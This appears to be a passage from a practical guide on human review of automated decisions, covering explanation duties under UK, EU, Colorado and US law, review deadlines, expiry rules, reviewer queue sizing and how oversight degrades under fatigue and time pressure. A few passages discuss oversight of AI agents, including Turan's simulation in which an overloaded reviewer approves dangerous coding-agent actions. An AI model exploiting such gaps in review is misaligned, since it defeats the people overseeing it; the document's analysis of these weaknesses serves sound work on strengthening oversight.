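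Under the draft, the organisation has to explain every such decision without waiting for a request. The explanation has to cover how and why the organisation reached this decision about this person, and the decision's effect. A general description of the system in a privacy notice is not enough. The explanation should also include the factors that contributed and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. For a loan, the applicant might need to know what data the system processed, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified.

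The draft doesn't mention counterfactuals. An organisation could include one, but it would still have to give the contributing factors.

Whether a person gets this explanation depends on how much attention a reviewer paid to them. In the ICO's recruitment case study, the employer would have to explain the decision to the red candidates, whom the manager barely looked at, but perhaps not to a green candidate whom the manager considered and turned down. An employer that wants to avoid writing explanations therefore has a reason to claim that its managers considered every candidate.

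### Colorado and California

Colorado's new law removes that incentive. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an automated system "materially influences" an important decision in fields such as employment, lending, housing, insurance or health care. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act lists making a recommendation as one way to affect the outcome, so a company can't escape the duty by having a reviewer approve what the system recommends.

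If the outcome is adverse, the company that used the system must send the person a notice within 30 days. The notice must contain:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it
- instructions for requesting more information, such as the system's name, its developer and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct wrong data and to ask for human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable"

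This explains less than it may seem to. A bank might write, "We refused your loan. A scoring system recommended refusal, and a member of staff agreed." That describes the decision and the system's role but doesn't mention the missed payment. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the notices by 1 January 2027, and those rules may require more detail. Companies can also withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so.

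The act takes effect on the same day and replaces an earlier Colorado law that never came into force. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay it. According to the law firm, insurers covered by Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms generally count as complying already, and most organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are largely exempt. The imaginary health insurer would therefore probably not have to send these notices, while a bank or an employer would.

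EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a US privacy advocacy group, criticises the exemptions for covering many of the organisations most likely to use AI for such decisions. It also points out that people can't sue a company that ignores their rights, because only the attorney general can enforce the act.

California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, require businesses to tell people in advance that they use such a system, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). People can then opt out, or ask for information about its use whatever the outcome. Someone who was refused a loan therefore has to know to ask. The firm's comparison with Colorado doesn't mention any requirement for counterfactuals.

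### US credit law

US lenders also have a much older duty to state the principal reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. This duty comes from the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Under Colorado's May 2026 act, a lender that sends the federal notice doesn't have to send a second one, as long as the first also contains what Colorado requires.

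A principal reason is different from a counterfactual, and in the loan example the two involve different factors. Compared with someone who earns 30 thousand and has never missed a payment, the applicant's low income lowered the score by 0.04 points and the missed payment lowered it by 0.15. The missed payment is therefore the main reason for the refusal, but the applicant would still have been refused without it, whereas a higher income would have been enough to pass.

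The best letter would give both the reason for the refusal and a change that would have led to approval. An applicant who reads only "missed payment" might spend a year keeping a clean record, apply again on the same income and be refused again. If the letter says only "an income of 37.5 thousand would have been enough", the applicant might never notice that the missed payment was the bank's error.

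### The rules compared

| Rule | Explanation required | Counterfactual required | Counterfactual accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, on request, at least for solely automated decisions with significant effects | No | Yes, a court could find it sufficient |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request, for listed high-risk uses, but probably with little effect before December 2027 | No | Probably as part of the explanation, which must also describe the system's role |
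| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Yes, without a request, for solely automated decisions with significant effects | No | Probably, alongside the factors that contributed |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Partly: the decision and the system's role, after an adverse outcome | No | As an addition to the notice |
| California | Information about the system's use, on request | None mentioned by Morrison Foerster | Unclear, but nothing suggests that a business couldn't add one |
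| US credit law | Yes, the principal reasons for a refusal | No | As an addition to the principal reasons |

These duties are owed mostly to the person affected. An organisation could comply with all of them and still show its reviewers only the word "refuse". Colorado comes closest to regulating what reviewers see. When someone asks for human review of an adverse decision, the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, and must consider the available, relevant primary evidence. The ICO similarly wants anyone reviewing a contested decision to see all the relevant data the system used, along with any new evidence from the person affected. Both rules concern reviews that take place after a decision has been made. For the first review, Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to enable reviewers to interpret the output correctly,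 but it doesn't prescribe counterfactuals either.

### Should an organisation require counterfactuals anyway?

An organisation could adopt its own rule that every refusal a person can contest must come with a counterfactual. The main argument is that this makes contesting easier. The patient with the knee injury needs to know that the insurer found no physiotherapy, and that finding it would have changed the recommendation, but doesn't need to understand the model. The ICO expects clear explanations to lead to fewer unnecessary challenges, and to more relevant ones when people do respond, which would also save the organisation work. That is plausible, but the experiments on counterfactuals by Warren, Keane and Byrne and by Röber and colleagues measured predictions and price estimates, so they can't show whether people appeal more successfully.

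One rule for all refusals would also be simpler to run, because the insurer wouldn't have to decide in each case whether its reviewer was involved enough to release it from the duty to explain. And it could tell people something useful without publishing its formula, although someone who collected enough counterfactuals could work out much of a simple formula.

The best objection to sending the model's counterfactual is that it explains the model's recommendation, while the person wants to know the reason for the decision. Suppose the reviewer opens the scanned letter, finds the physiotherapy notes and still refuses the scan because the patient had the same scan a month ago. A decision letter saying that physiotherapy would have changed the outcome would be false, and the patient would appeal on the wrong point and lose. Automatically sending the model's counterfactual would produce false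 letters like this whenever a reviewer agrees with the recommendation for a different reason, which is often when the reviewer has done the most work.

Applicants may also take a counterfactual as a promise, although a new model or another missed payment could make it untrue. A rule that demands a counterfactual for every refusal would force staff to produce useless ones, for example when the policy doesn't cover a treatment and nothing about the patient could change that. A counterfactual could sometimes help people cheat by revealing which figure to falsify. Colorado's act doesn't require a company to make disclosures that would compromise a fraud prevention programme it is legally required to have.

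These objections count more against requiring a counterfactual for every refusal than against using counterfactuals at all. The insurer could require one when the patient can correct or supply a fact that would have changed the outcome, and have the reviewer confirm that this fact was the reason for the refusal. The letter would give that reason first, then the counterfactual and how long the counterfactual holds. Other refusal letters would give only the reason.

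Suppose that 120 of the 600 daily cases end in refusal and that confirming a prepared counterfactual takes 30 seconds. Doing this for every refusal would take 60 of the insurer's 95 spare minutes a day. The check of 100 scanned records, which needs 2,000 minutes, would then take 57 working days instead of 21. If only 40 of the refusals depend on a fact the patient could correct or supply, the narrower rule would take 20 minutes a day, and the records check would take 27 working days.

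## Setting review deadlines and deciding what happens when they pass

The patient with the injured knee has to wait while a reviewer works through the checks on the insurer's screen. The insurer therefore needs both a deadline for deciding each case and a minimum time for a proper review. Laws mostly set only the deadline, which a reviewer can always meet by clicking "accept" without reviewing the case properly. The insurer also needs an expiry rule, which determines what happens to a case if its deadline passes without a decision, and under some of these rules the insurer benefits from being late.

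### The latest time

The deadline should depend on when waiting starts to do harm. Someone whose knee has hurt for months probably loses little by waiting three more days. Suppose another patient has back pain and sudden weakness in both legs, and the doctor wants a scan within 24 hours because the damage could become permanent. Arranging the scan takes six hours, and the insurer reserves four hours for a second reviewer in case the first one can't decide. That leaves 14 hours for the first review.

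The deadline should run from when the doctor sends the request. If it runs from when a reviewer opens the case, it leaves out the time in the queue, which is nearly all of the wait. A review takes six minutes, so cutting it to three would directly save the patient only three minutes. Any further saving would come from moving the queue faster, and reviewers would miss more errors.

### The least time

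To find out how long a proper review takes, the insurer can time experienced reviewers on old cases where it already knows the right answer. Suppose it tries four time limits and gets these results:

| Minutes per case | Wrong recommendations caught | Errors corrected per day, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 9 |
| 4 | 50% | 15 |
| 6 | 60% | 18 |
| 8 | 63% | About 19 |

Giving reviewers six minutes per case instead of four corrects three more errors a day. Eight minutes would correct only one more than six and would take 4,800 minutes a day, more than the ten reviewers have. Six minutes is therefore a sensible figure for planning. The extra steps on the new screen bring the average to nearly seven minutes, so the insurer should repeat the timing with that screen.

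An average is a poor minimum, though, because some cases are simple enough to review faster. A better minimum is the shortest time in which anyone in the trial found and corrected an error, say 90 seconds. If a reviewer accepts a refusal faster than that, the insurer could send the case to a second reviewer. Locking the "accept" button for 90 seconds would be easier to set up, but reviewers could spend the time looking at something else.

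### What the law allows

Legal limits apply to different stages of a decision, so they are not directly comparable.

| Rule | What the organisation must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Act on a request for human intervention | One month, extendable by two |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Send a notice after an adverse decision | 30 days |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Answer a worker's request for review | Two weeks |
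| US employer health plans | Decide a request for care in advance | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise 15 days, extendable by 15 |
| US Medicare Advantage plans | Decide a request for care in advance | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise usually seven days |
| US credit law | Tell an applicant the decision | 30 days after a complete application |

Under Article 12A of the UK GDPR, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, the month starts once the organisation has received the request, any information it needed to identify the person, and any fee. The ICO's draft guidance allows the extra two months if a request is complex or the person makes several, and the organisation must explain the extension within the first month. These deadlines apply after the automated decision, so someone refused a loan by a model could wait three months for a person to look at the case. The guidance doesn't require the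 lender to suspend the refusal in the meantime.

Colorado's 30-day limit applies only to the notice. The Colorado General Assembly set no deadline for the human review that a person can then request, though the attorney general's forthcoming rules could add one.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If a worker asks for a review of an automated decision, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. Read literally, these rules can make a correction due before the reply. A worker who asks for a review 10 days after the decision might not get a reply until day 24, ten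 days after the correction was due.

The US limits for medical care apply before the decision, which makes them more useful to a patient. Employer health plans come under a federal regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. The seven-day limit for their ordinary requests dates from January 2026. The doctor's request for the back scan allows 24 hours, but either kind of plan may take 72, so an insurer that used the legal limit as its own deadline could comply with the law and still answer two days too late.

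Patients may also have to sue to enforce a deadline. *Cigna allegedly ran the clock on a teen's mental health claims* (Romero, 2026) describes a Colorado father's lawsuit against the insurer Cigna over his son's residential mental health treatment. The father alleges that Cigna missed statutory deadlines and changed its reasons for refusal over several appeals.

### What time pressure does to judgement

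Some of the best evidence comes from patent examiners, because the US Patent Office gives them less time per application each time they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used data on more than a million applications to follow about 9,000 examiners through their promotions. For inventions in artificial intelligence, examiners had 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade studied and 23.4 at the highest. As examiners' time roughly halved, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The overall grant rate was 68%.

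Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and less often objected that an invention was obvious, an objection that takes particularly long to prepare. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, since inventors who won US patents from promoted examiners were less likely to also win them in Europe and Japan. Promotion to the top grades also brings less supervision, which could explain part of the rise in grant rates, but Frakes and Wasserman found that rates also rose at the lower promotions, where supervision stayed the same.

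A patent examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting an application has to grant it, so running out of time leads to a patent. For the insurer's reviewers, the easy option is to accept the model's recommendation. If time pressure affects them similarly, they will let through more wrongful refusals as well as more wrongful approvals.

The evidence on drug approvals is more disputed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. No law requires it to meet these deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline more often turned out to have serious safety problems. He corrected his figures after the FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study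 Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the most serious type of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) then analysed 337 drugs. Those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new warning of this type and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, and the standard error of the second figure implies a 95% range of about 1.5 to 32. *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli (who was an economist at the FDA), reported further errors in the data and missing explanatory factors. After they corrected the errors and added the factors, the link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems was neither robust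 nor statistically significant.

Even if the link is real, haste may not be the cause, because difficult drugs take longer to assess and so are more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches. The effect on timing is clearer. Carpenter and colleagues found that once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, a peak that did not exist before the deadline. The insurer should expect its own decisions to bunch up before deadlines too, and could check whether reviewers miss more errors in the last hour than earlier in the day.

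Neither the examiners nor the FDA's staff were checking an AI's recommendations. The closest evidence on that kind of review comes from Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with a compulsory ten-second wait, which suggests that a little more time can help. The experiment doesn't show what the insurer would lose by giving reviewers three minutes instead of six, so the insurer needs to run its own timed reviews.

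### 1.2 seconds per case

The US insurer Cigna's bulk refusals are an extreme example of review without a minimum time. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that the company's doctors signed off refusals without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former company doctor. The process relied on an algorithm called PxDx. Over two months in 2022, Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way, and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the reporting cited in NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025).

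Reviewing 300,000 refusals takes doctors 100 hours in total at 1.2 seconds each, and 30,000 hours at six minutes each. Not every claim needs six minutes, and some refusals may follow from a simple rule that a computer applies more reliably than a doctor. But an insurer that refuses claims on that basis should say that a computer made the decision. A doctor's signature after 1.2 seconds can't add much accuracy, and it may lead patients to think that a doctor has considered their case.

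Patients sued Cigna in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of using the PxDx algorithm to refuse thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. Cigna called the original reporting "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

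On 31 March 2025 a federal court let the case proceed. The two sides were still gathering evidence as of their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August 2026, so the court had not yet decided whether the process was unlawful. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides had agreed to coordinate questioning of its witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut.

### Four expiry rules

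When a deadline passes without a decision, the insurer could:

- let the model's recommendation take effect
- do nothing until someone reviews the case
- give the patient what they asked for
- send the case to another body

Suppose 100 cases expire in which the model recommended refusing a scan, and ten of those recommendations are wrong. A scan costs the insurer $500, and an outside review costs it $150. Suppose also that the outside body makes no mistakes. If the insurer had reviewed the cases on time, it would have caught its usual 60% of the errors and approved six scans, for $3,000.

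| What happens | Scans the insurer pays for | Patients wrongly left without a scan | Insurer's cost compared with reviewing on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review on time | 6 | 4 | – |
| The recommendation takes effect | 0 | 10 | $3,000 less |
| Nothing, until review | 0 so far | 10 so far | $3,000 less so far |
| The patient gets the scan | 100 | 0 | $47,000 more |
| Another body decides | 10 | 0, after a further wait | $17,000 more |

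If the model recommends refusal and its recommendation takes effect when the deadline passes, the patient bears the risk of a wrongful refusal. The insurer saves money by being late, and it also saves ten hours of reviewers' time. If the model recommends approval, the insurer bears the risk instead. Medicare Advantage has a milder version of this rule for first decisions. If the plan misses its deadline, the request is treated as refused under 42 CFR 422.568, but the patient can appeal straight away. In Colorado, a company could hardly let the recommendation take effect automatically when someone has asked for human review, because the reviewer must be a person who "does not default to the system output".

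If nothing changes until a reviewer decides, a late review protects people who already have what they need. Under the European Union's Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. If the reviewer is late, a courier keeps working at the platform's risk, so the platform has a reason to hurry. But a patient who needs a scan approved goes without it while the review is late, and has no refusal to appeal against.

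Deemed approval, which grants a request if the deadline passes without a decision, makes the organisation bear the consequences of delay. The EU's Services Directive does this for many business licences. Under Article 13(4), the applicant gets the licence if the authority doesn't respond in time, unless the country has justified a different arrangement on public interest grounds. That exception matters because an unsuitable business with a licence may harm other people. Deemed approval also gives organisations a reason to refuse requests without reviewing them. In the example, an insurer that refused all 100 requests unread on the last afternoon would save $50,000 on scans. It might also ask for unnecessary documents if doing so pauses the deadline. Deemed approval therefore works properly only with a minimum review time and some check on late refusals.

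Medicare Advantage uses the fourth rule for appeals. Under 42 CFR 422.590, a plan that misses the deadline for an appeal counts as having upheld its own refusal, and it must send the file to an independent reviewer without the patient having to do anything. Employer health plans have a weaker version, in which a missed deadline generally lets the patient go to court without first completing the plan's appeals. Few people will sue over a knee scan, so this version gives the plan much less reason to be on time.

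Sending expired cases to another body makes the patient wait longer, and that body may have a queue too. It also has to be at least as competent as the insurer's reviewers. If it charged nothing, the insurer could save money by letting its most time-consuming cases expire, so the fee should be higher than the cost of a proper review.

### Matching the rule to the case

If the deadline for reviewing the urgent back scan passes, the patient should get the scan. An unnecessary scan costs $500, while a missed injury could leave the patient unable to walk. The insurer could alert an on-call doctor after 10 hours and approve the scan automatically after 14. Some urgent treatments, such as major operations, are dangerous, and approving them without review could harm the patient. The treating doctor has already judged the operation worthwhile, which is a good reason not to refuse it by default, but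 having an outside doctor decide within hours would be safer than automatic approval or refusal.

The fourth rule suits a loan refusal better. If the bank had to grant every late application, some people would end up with repayments they couldn't afford, and the bank would probably rush to refuse more applications before the deadline. If the refusal took effect once the deadline passed, the bank would have little reason to review it on time. If nothing happened, the applicant could miss out on buying a house. The bank could instead pay an outside reviewer to decide within a few days, and hold the interest rate it had quoted until then. US lenders have 30 days for the whole process, so the bank would have to set its own deadline at perhaps 20 days to leave time for the outside review.

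Before an AI agent does something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database, it should wait for a person to review the request. The user has to wait too, but a delay usually does less harm than a permanent loss. Requests should also expire, because the files may have changed since the agent asked. If an agent proposes a deletion on Monday and a reviewer approves it on Friday, the agent might delete four days of new work. Once a request expires, the agent should have to check the files again and submit a new one.

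Waiting for a reviewer can cause irreversible harm. If an agent finds an attacker copying customer records, nobody can recover the records that leak while the reviewer is asleep. The organisation can prepare by approving in advance a stopgap that is easy to undo, such as disconnecting the server from the network. The agent could then do that at once, but wait for a person's approval before wiping the server.

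## Sizing and monitoring the review queue

An expiry rule matters less if few cases reach their deadline, which depends mostly on how busy the reviewers are. Waits stay short until reviewers are busy about 90% of the time, then grow very quickly. A short queue doesn't prove that the reviews are good, so the insurer has to measure separately how many errors reviewers catch.

### Utilisation and Little's law

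Utilisation is the review time needed divided by the review time available. The insurer's 600 daily cases need 3,600 minutes and its ten reviewers have 4,200, so utilisation is 86%. At 100% or more, the backlog grows without limit. This happens even at exactly 100%, because reviewers who run out of cases on a quiet morning can't recover that time when many arrive in the afternoon.

Under Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) applies the law to queues with several servers, like the insurer's. A supervisor can use it to estimate the average wait without timing individual cases. About 1.4 cases reach the insurer per working minute, so if the supervisor checks the queue at random moments and finds an average of 14 cases waiting, the average wait is about ten minutes.

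### What makes a queue slow

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study teams that check AI output. They treat the whole team as one server and use a classic formula for the average time before a review starts:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

- ρ/(1 − ρ) measures congestion, where ρ is utilisation. It is 1 at a utilisation of 50%, 6 at the insurer's 86% and 34 at 97%.
- (1 + c²)/2 measures variability. Here c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean, so it is zero if every review takes equally long.
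- m/C is the mean review time divided by the team's capacity. With six-minute reviews and ten reviewers, it is 0.6 minutes.

More variable review times can lengthen the wait considerably, even when the average review time stays the same. If every review takes exactly six minutes, the mean wait is 6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 1.8 minutes. If 90% of reviews take four minutes and 10% take 24, the average review is still six minutes, but the mean wait doubles to 3.6 minutes. If 95% take four minutes and 5% take 44, the average review is again six minutes, but the mean wait is 5.6 minutes.

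Some of the longest cases are ones that come back because a reviewer missed an error. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, AI help cuts the mean time per task from 60 minutes to 51 but raises c² from 0.1 to 1.25, because a few errors need long repairs later. If the team would have been less than 76% busy without AI, tasks wait longer with it. The insurer should therefore count appeals as review time if the same people handle them. If six of the day's 12 missed errors lead to half-hour appeals, the appeals take 180 minutes and raise utilisation from 86% to 90%.

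The formula also assumes that requests arrive at random, and requests that arrive in bursts wait longer. An approximation that Bartolucci and Vivo describe accounts for this by replacing the 1 in the variability factor with a measure of how clustered the arrivals are. For example, if doctors send most of their requests just after morning clinics, this measure might be 3. If c² is 1, the mean wait would then be twice as long as with random arrivals.

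### The insurer's waiting times

Treating ten reviewers as a single fast one overstates the wait a little, because a case that arrives while any of the ten is free can start at once. The standard many-server formula, Erlang C, allows for this. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026), a paper on computer networks, derives it in an appendix. Let k be the number of reviewers, λ the number of arrivals per minute, μ the number of cases one reviewer finishes per minute, and a = λ/μ. Then:

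- A = the sum of aⁿ/n! for n from 0 to k − 1
- B = aᵏ/(k! × (1 − ρ))
- chance of waiting = B/(A + B)
- mean wait = chance of waiting/(kμ − λ)

With 600 cases spread over 420 minutes, λ is 1.43, μ is 1/6 and a is 8.57. A is then about 3,398 and B is about 4,129, so 55% of cases wait. Dividing 0.55 by 0.238 gives a mean wait of 2.3 minutes across all cases, including those that don't wait.

| Cases a day | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | One case in 20 waits longer than | Average number waiting |
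|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 86% | 55% | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 |
| 640 | 91% | 71% | 5 minutes | 19 minutes | 8 |
| 680 | 97% | 90% | 19 minutes | 61 minutes | 31 |
| 690 | 99% | 95% | 40 minutes | 124 minutes | 65 |
| 700 | 100% | – | Grows without limit | – | – |

With 13% more cases, the mean wait rises from 2 minutes to 19. These figures assume that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, review times follow an exponential distribution (most are short, a few are long, and c² is 1), any reviewer can take any case, and waiting cases carry over to the next working day. The figures count only working minutes, so they exclude the overnight wait for a request that arrives at nine in the evening. They are also long-run averages. A queue this close to capacity takes days to settle, so the wait on any one day could be far from 19 minutes.

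A 19-minute wait does no harm to a patient whose review has to finish within 14 hours, but when the team is that busy, one absence can create a backlog that lasts for days. At 600 cases a day, two reviewers can be away for a week and the backlog reaches only 200 cases, which the full team clears in two days. At 680 cases a day, the backlog reaches 250 cases if just one reviewer is away for a week. The full team can then reduce it by only 20 cases a day, so clearing it takes more than 12 working days.

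Cases wait longer as the insurer's reviewers fill their spare minutes. The new review screen, the reviewers' confidence ratings and the confirmed counterfactuals together take 525 of the 600 spare minutes. They raise the average review to nearly seven minutes, utilisation to 98% and the mean wait from 2 minutes to 36. If reviewers also spent the remaining 75 minutes checking scanned records, utilisation would reach 100% and the backlog would keep growing. Either someone else has to check the records or the insurer needs an eleventh reviewer, who would cut the mean wait to about 4 minutes before the records check is added.

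Cases wait much less when reviewers share one queue. If each reviewer had a separate list of 60 cases a day, the mean wait would be 36 minutes instead of 2, because one reviewer could sit idle while cases piled up for a colleague. Larger teams also need proportionally less spare capacity. The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) gives figures for 117 servers with enough work to keep 100 of them busy. Their utilisation is 85%, about the same as the insurer's, but only 6.4% of arrivals have to wait.

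Reviewers may also respond to a long queue by checking less. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a sensible reviewer examines an output only if its chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of a minute's delay to the queue/(effectiveness of a minute's review × cost of a missed error)

A busier queue makes delay more harmful, which raises the threshold, the chance of error above which reviewers check an output. In one of the paper's examples, risky outputs become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then approve an output that has a 25% chance of being wrong without checking it. The parameters are invented, but the mechanism is plausible and can occur even when reviewers are diligent. A queue can therefore look stable because reviewers are approving outputs without checking them.

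### Which cases go to review

The insurer reviews every case, so its reviewers' workload depends only on the requests doctors submit. Many organisations send only some cases to a reviewer and let the model's recommendation take effect in the rest, so the rule that selects cases for review determines their reviewers' workload.

A confidence threshold is the simplest such rule. If the insurer in the calibration example sends reviewers only the cases marked below 95% confidence, they receive 200 cases containing 22 of the 30 errors, and utilisation falls to 29%. The other eight errors take effect without review. Five of them concern patients with scanned pages, who make up only an eighth of the patients whose cases go unreviewed.

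A model can also abstain when it can't narrow a case down to one answer. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention...*, use prediction sets for this, and send a case to review if its set contains both possible answers or neither. The queue is stable only if

arrival rate × abstention rate < number of reviewers × cases each can finish in the same period

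They tested several versions on 15 public datasets in which one answer, such as fraud or a malignant tumour, was rarer than the other and worse to miss. The last column of this table applies their abstention rates to the insurer's capacity of 700 reviews a day.

| How the model forms its sets | Rare cases whose set contains the right answer | Cases sent to review | Inflow at which 700 daily reviews run out |
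|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all cases | 30.5% | 12.5% | 5,600 a day |
| A separate cut-off for each answer | 92.2% | 38.3% | About 1,830 a day |
| Separate cut-offs plus a rule based on the cost of errors | 97.7% | 71.9% | About 970 a day |

The rule that sends the fewest cases to review also gives rare cases the least protection. Singh and colleagues suggest raising the model's permitted error rate when reviewers are short of time, so that more of its prediction sets contain a single answer. This keeps the queue stable by letting more errors through. In their cost model, they also assume that reviewers err at a constant rate however many cases they get, but acknowledge that fatigue could make this assumption false.

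The threshold can also change from hour to hour. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove that the best policy in their model sends fewer cases to review as the backlog grows and more when the AI becomes less reliable. If a hospital switches to scanned letters during a busy week, the backlog is a reason to review fewer cases, while the AI's lower reliability is a reason to review more. When the combination of inflow and unreliability is high enough, no policy can meet the safety standard and also keep the queue from growing without limit. The model assumes that the organisation always knows how reliable its AI is, but the insurer would learn this only through checks. A rule like this would also make a patient's chance of a review depend on how many other people asked for care that day.

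### Who reviews which case

Some methods also choose the reviewer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that learns from past cases how likely each reviewer is to be right about a given kind of case. Each past case needs a decision from only one reviewer. The system then assigns new cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding any reviewer's capacity. Without the capacity limits, the best reviewer could be assigned every case. In tests on fraud detection, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods, but the nine fraud analysts were simulated.

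*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that also considers how many cases a reviewer has already done that day. Reviewers in its simulation improve briefly as they warm up and then decline. In one set of tests, they start at 70–90% accuracy, peak at 80–100% and can sink to 40–50%. FALCON gives them hard cases while they are fresh and leaves more to the AI as they tire. It beat the other methods on all the datasets, but that is to be expected, because the simulated reviewers tire and the other methods don't account for it. Zhang and colleagues took the shape of the accuracy curve from psychology research and did not fit it to real reviewers. The simulated reviewers also recover only overnight, so the simulation can't show how much a short break would help.

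An 8.4% saving might be worth having, but matching cases to particular reviewers breaks up the shared queue. In the extreme case of ten separate lists, the insurer's mean wait was 36 minutes instead of 2. A reasonable compromise is to reserve a few difficult kinds of case for specialists and let any reviewer take the rest.

### When more review lets more danger through

Sending every case to a person may not be the safest rule if the person gets tired. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting a folder or publishing new software. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model scored most of the unclear actions for risk, and those that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

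The reviewer made no mistakes at first. After 10, 25 or 50 reviews, depending on the run, reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
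| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the model sends a larger share of actions to human review, the reviewer spends attention on harmless actions and then approves dangerous ones. Sending a smaller share keeps the reviewer alert for more of the dangerous actions in the queue, but the model wrongly allows some others without review.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says that the result follows directly from it, so the simulation shows that too much review could make a system less safe, but not how much is too much for real people. It also assumes one reviewer does all the work, while an organisation could share it among several or schedule breaks. The insurer should find out whether its own reviewers catch fewer errors late in the day, and shouldn't stop reviewing a third of its cases on this evidence.

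### Watching the queue

The average wait for finished cases leaves out cases still open, which may include the longest waits. A request that sits in the wrong folder for two weeks doesn't affect the average until someone finds and reviews it. Tracking the age of the oldest open case makes such a delay visible while the request is still waiting. The insurer should track this age separately for urgent and ordinary requests, since eight hours is a short wait for a sore knee but more than half the time allowed for the urgent back scan.

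The share of cases past their deadline is the best single measure of whether the team is large enough. It must include cases that the expiry rule closed. Otherwise an overloaded team will appear to meet its deadlines, because the rule keeps removing cases from its queue.

Time per case gives an early warning of falling review quality. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the cases get more complex. Either could mean that reviewers have stopped checking, although faster reviews may also come from practice or a better-designed screen. Mitchell and colleagues warn that timing reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure loses its value once people aim for it.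 Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a case open without working on it.

### What the override rate hides

The override rate is the share of all recommendations that reviewers change. It costs nothing to collect, but it mixes up the quality of the model with the quality of the review. If reviewers never change a right recommendation, then:

override rate = model's error rate × catch rate

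The insurer's reviewers change 18 of 600 recommendations, or 3%. Because the model is wrong in 5% of cases, their catch rate is 60%. If the model were wrong in only 3% of cases, the same 18 changes would mean they had caught every error. Reviewers could also reach 3% by changing 18 correct recommendations and missing every error.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose it falls from 3% to 2% after a model update. If reviewers still catch 60% of errors, the model's error rate has fallen from 5% to 3.3%. If they now catch only 40%, the error rate is still 5% and reviewers are missing six more errors a day.

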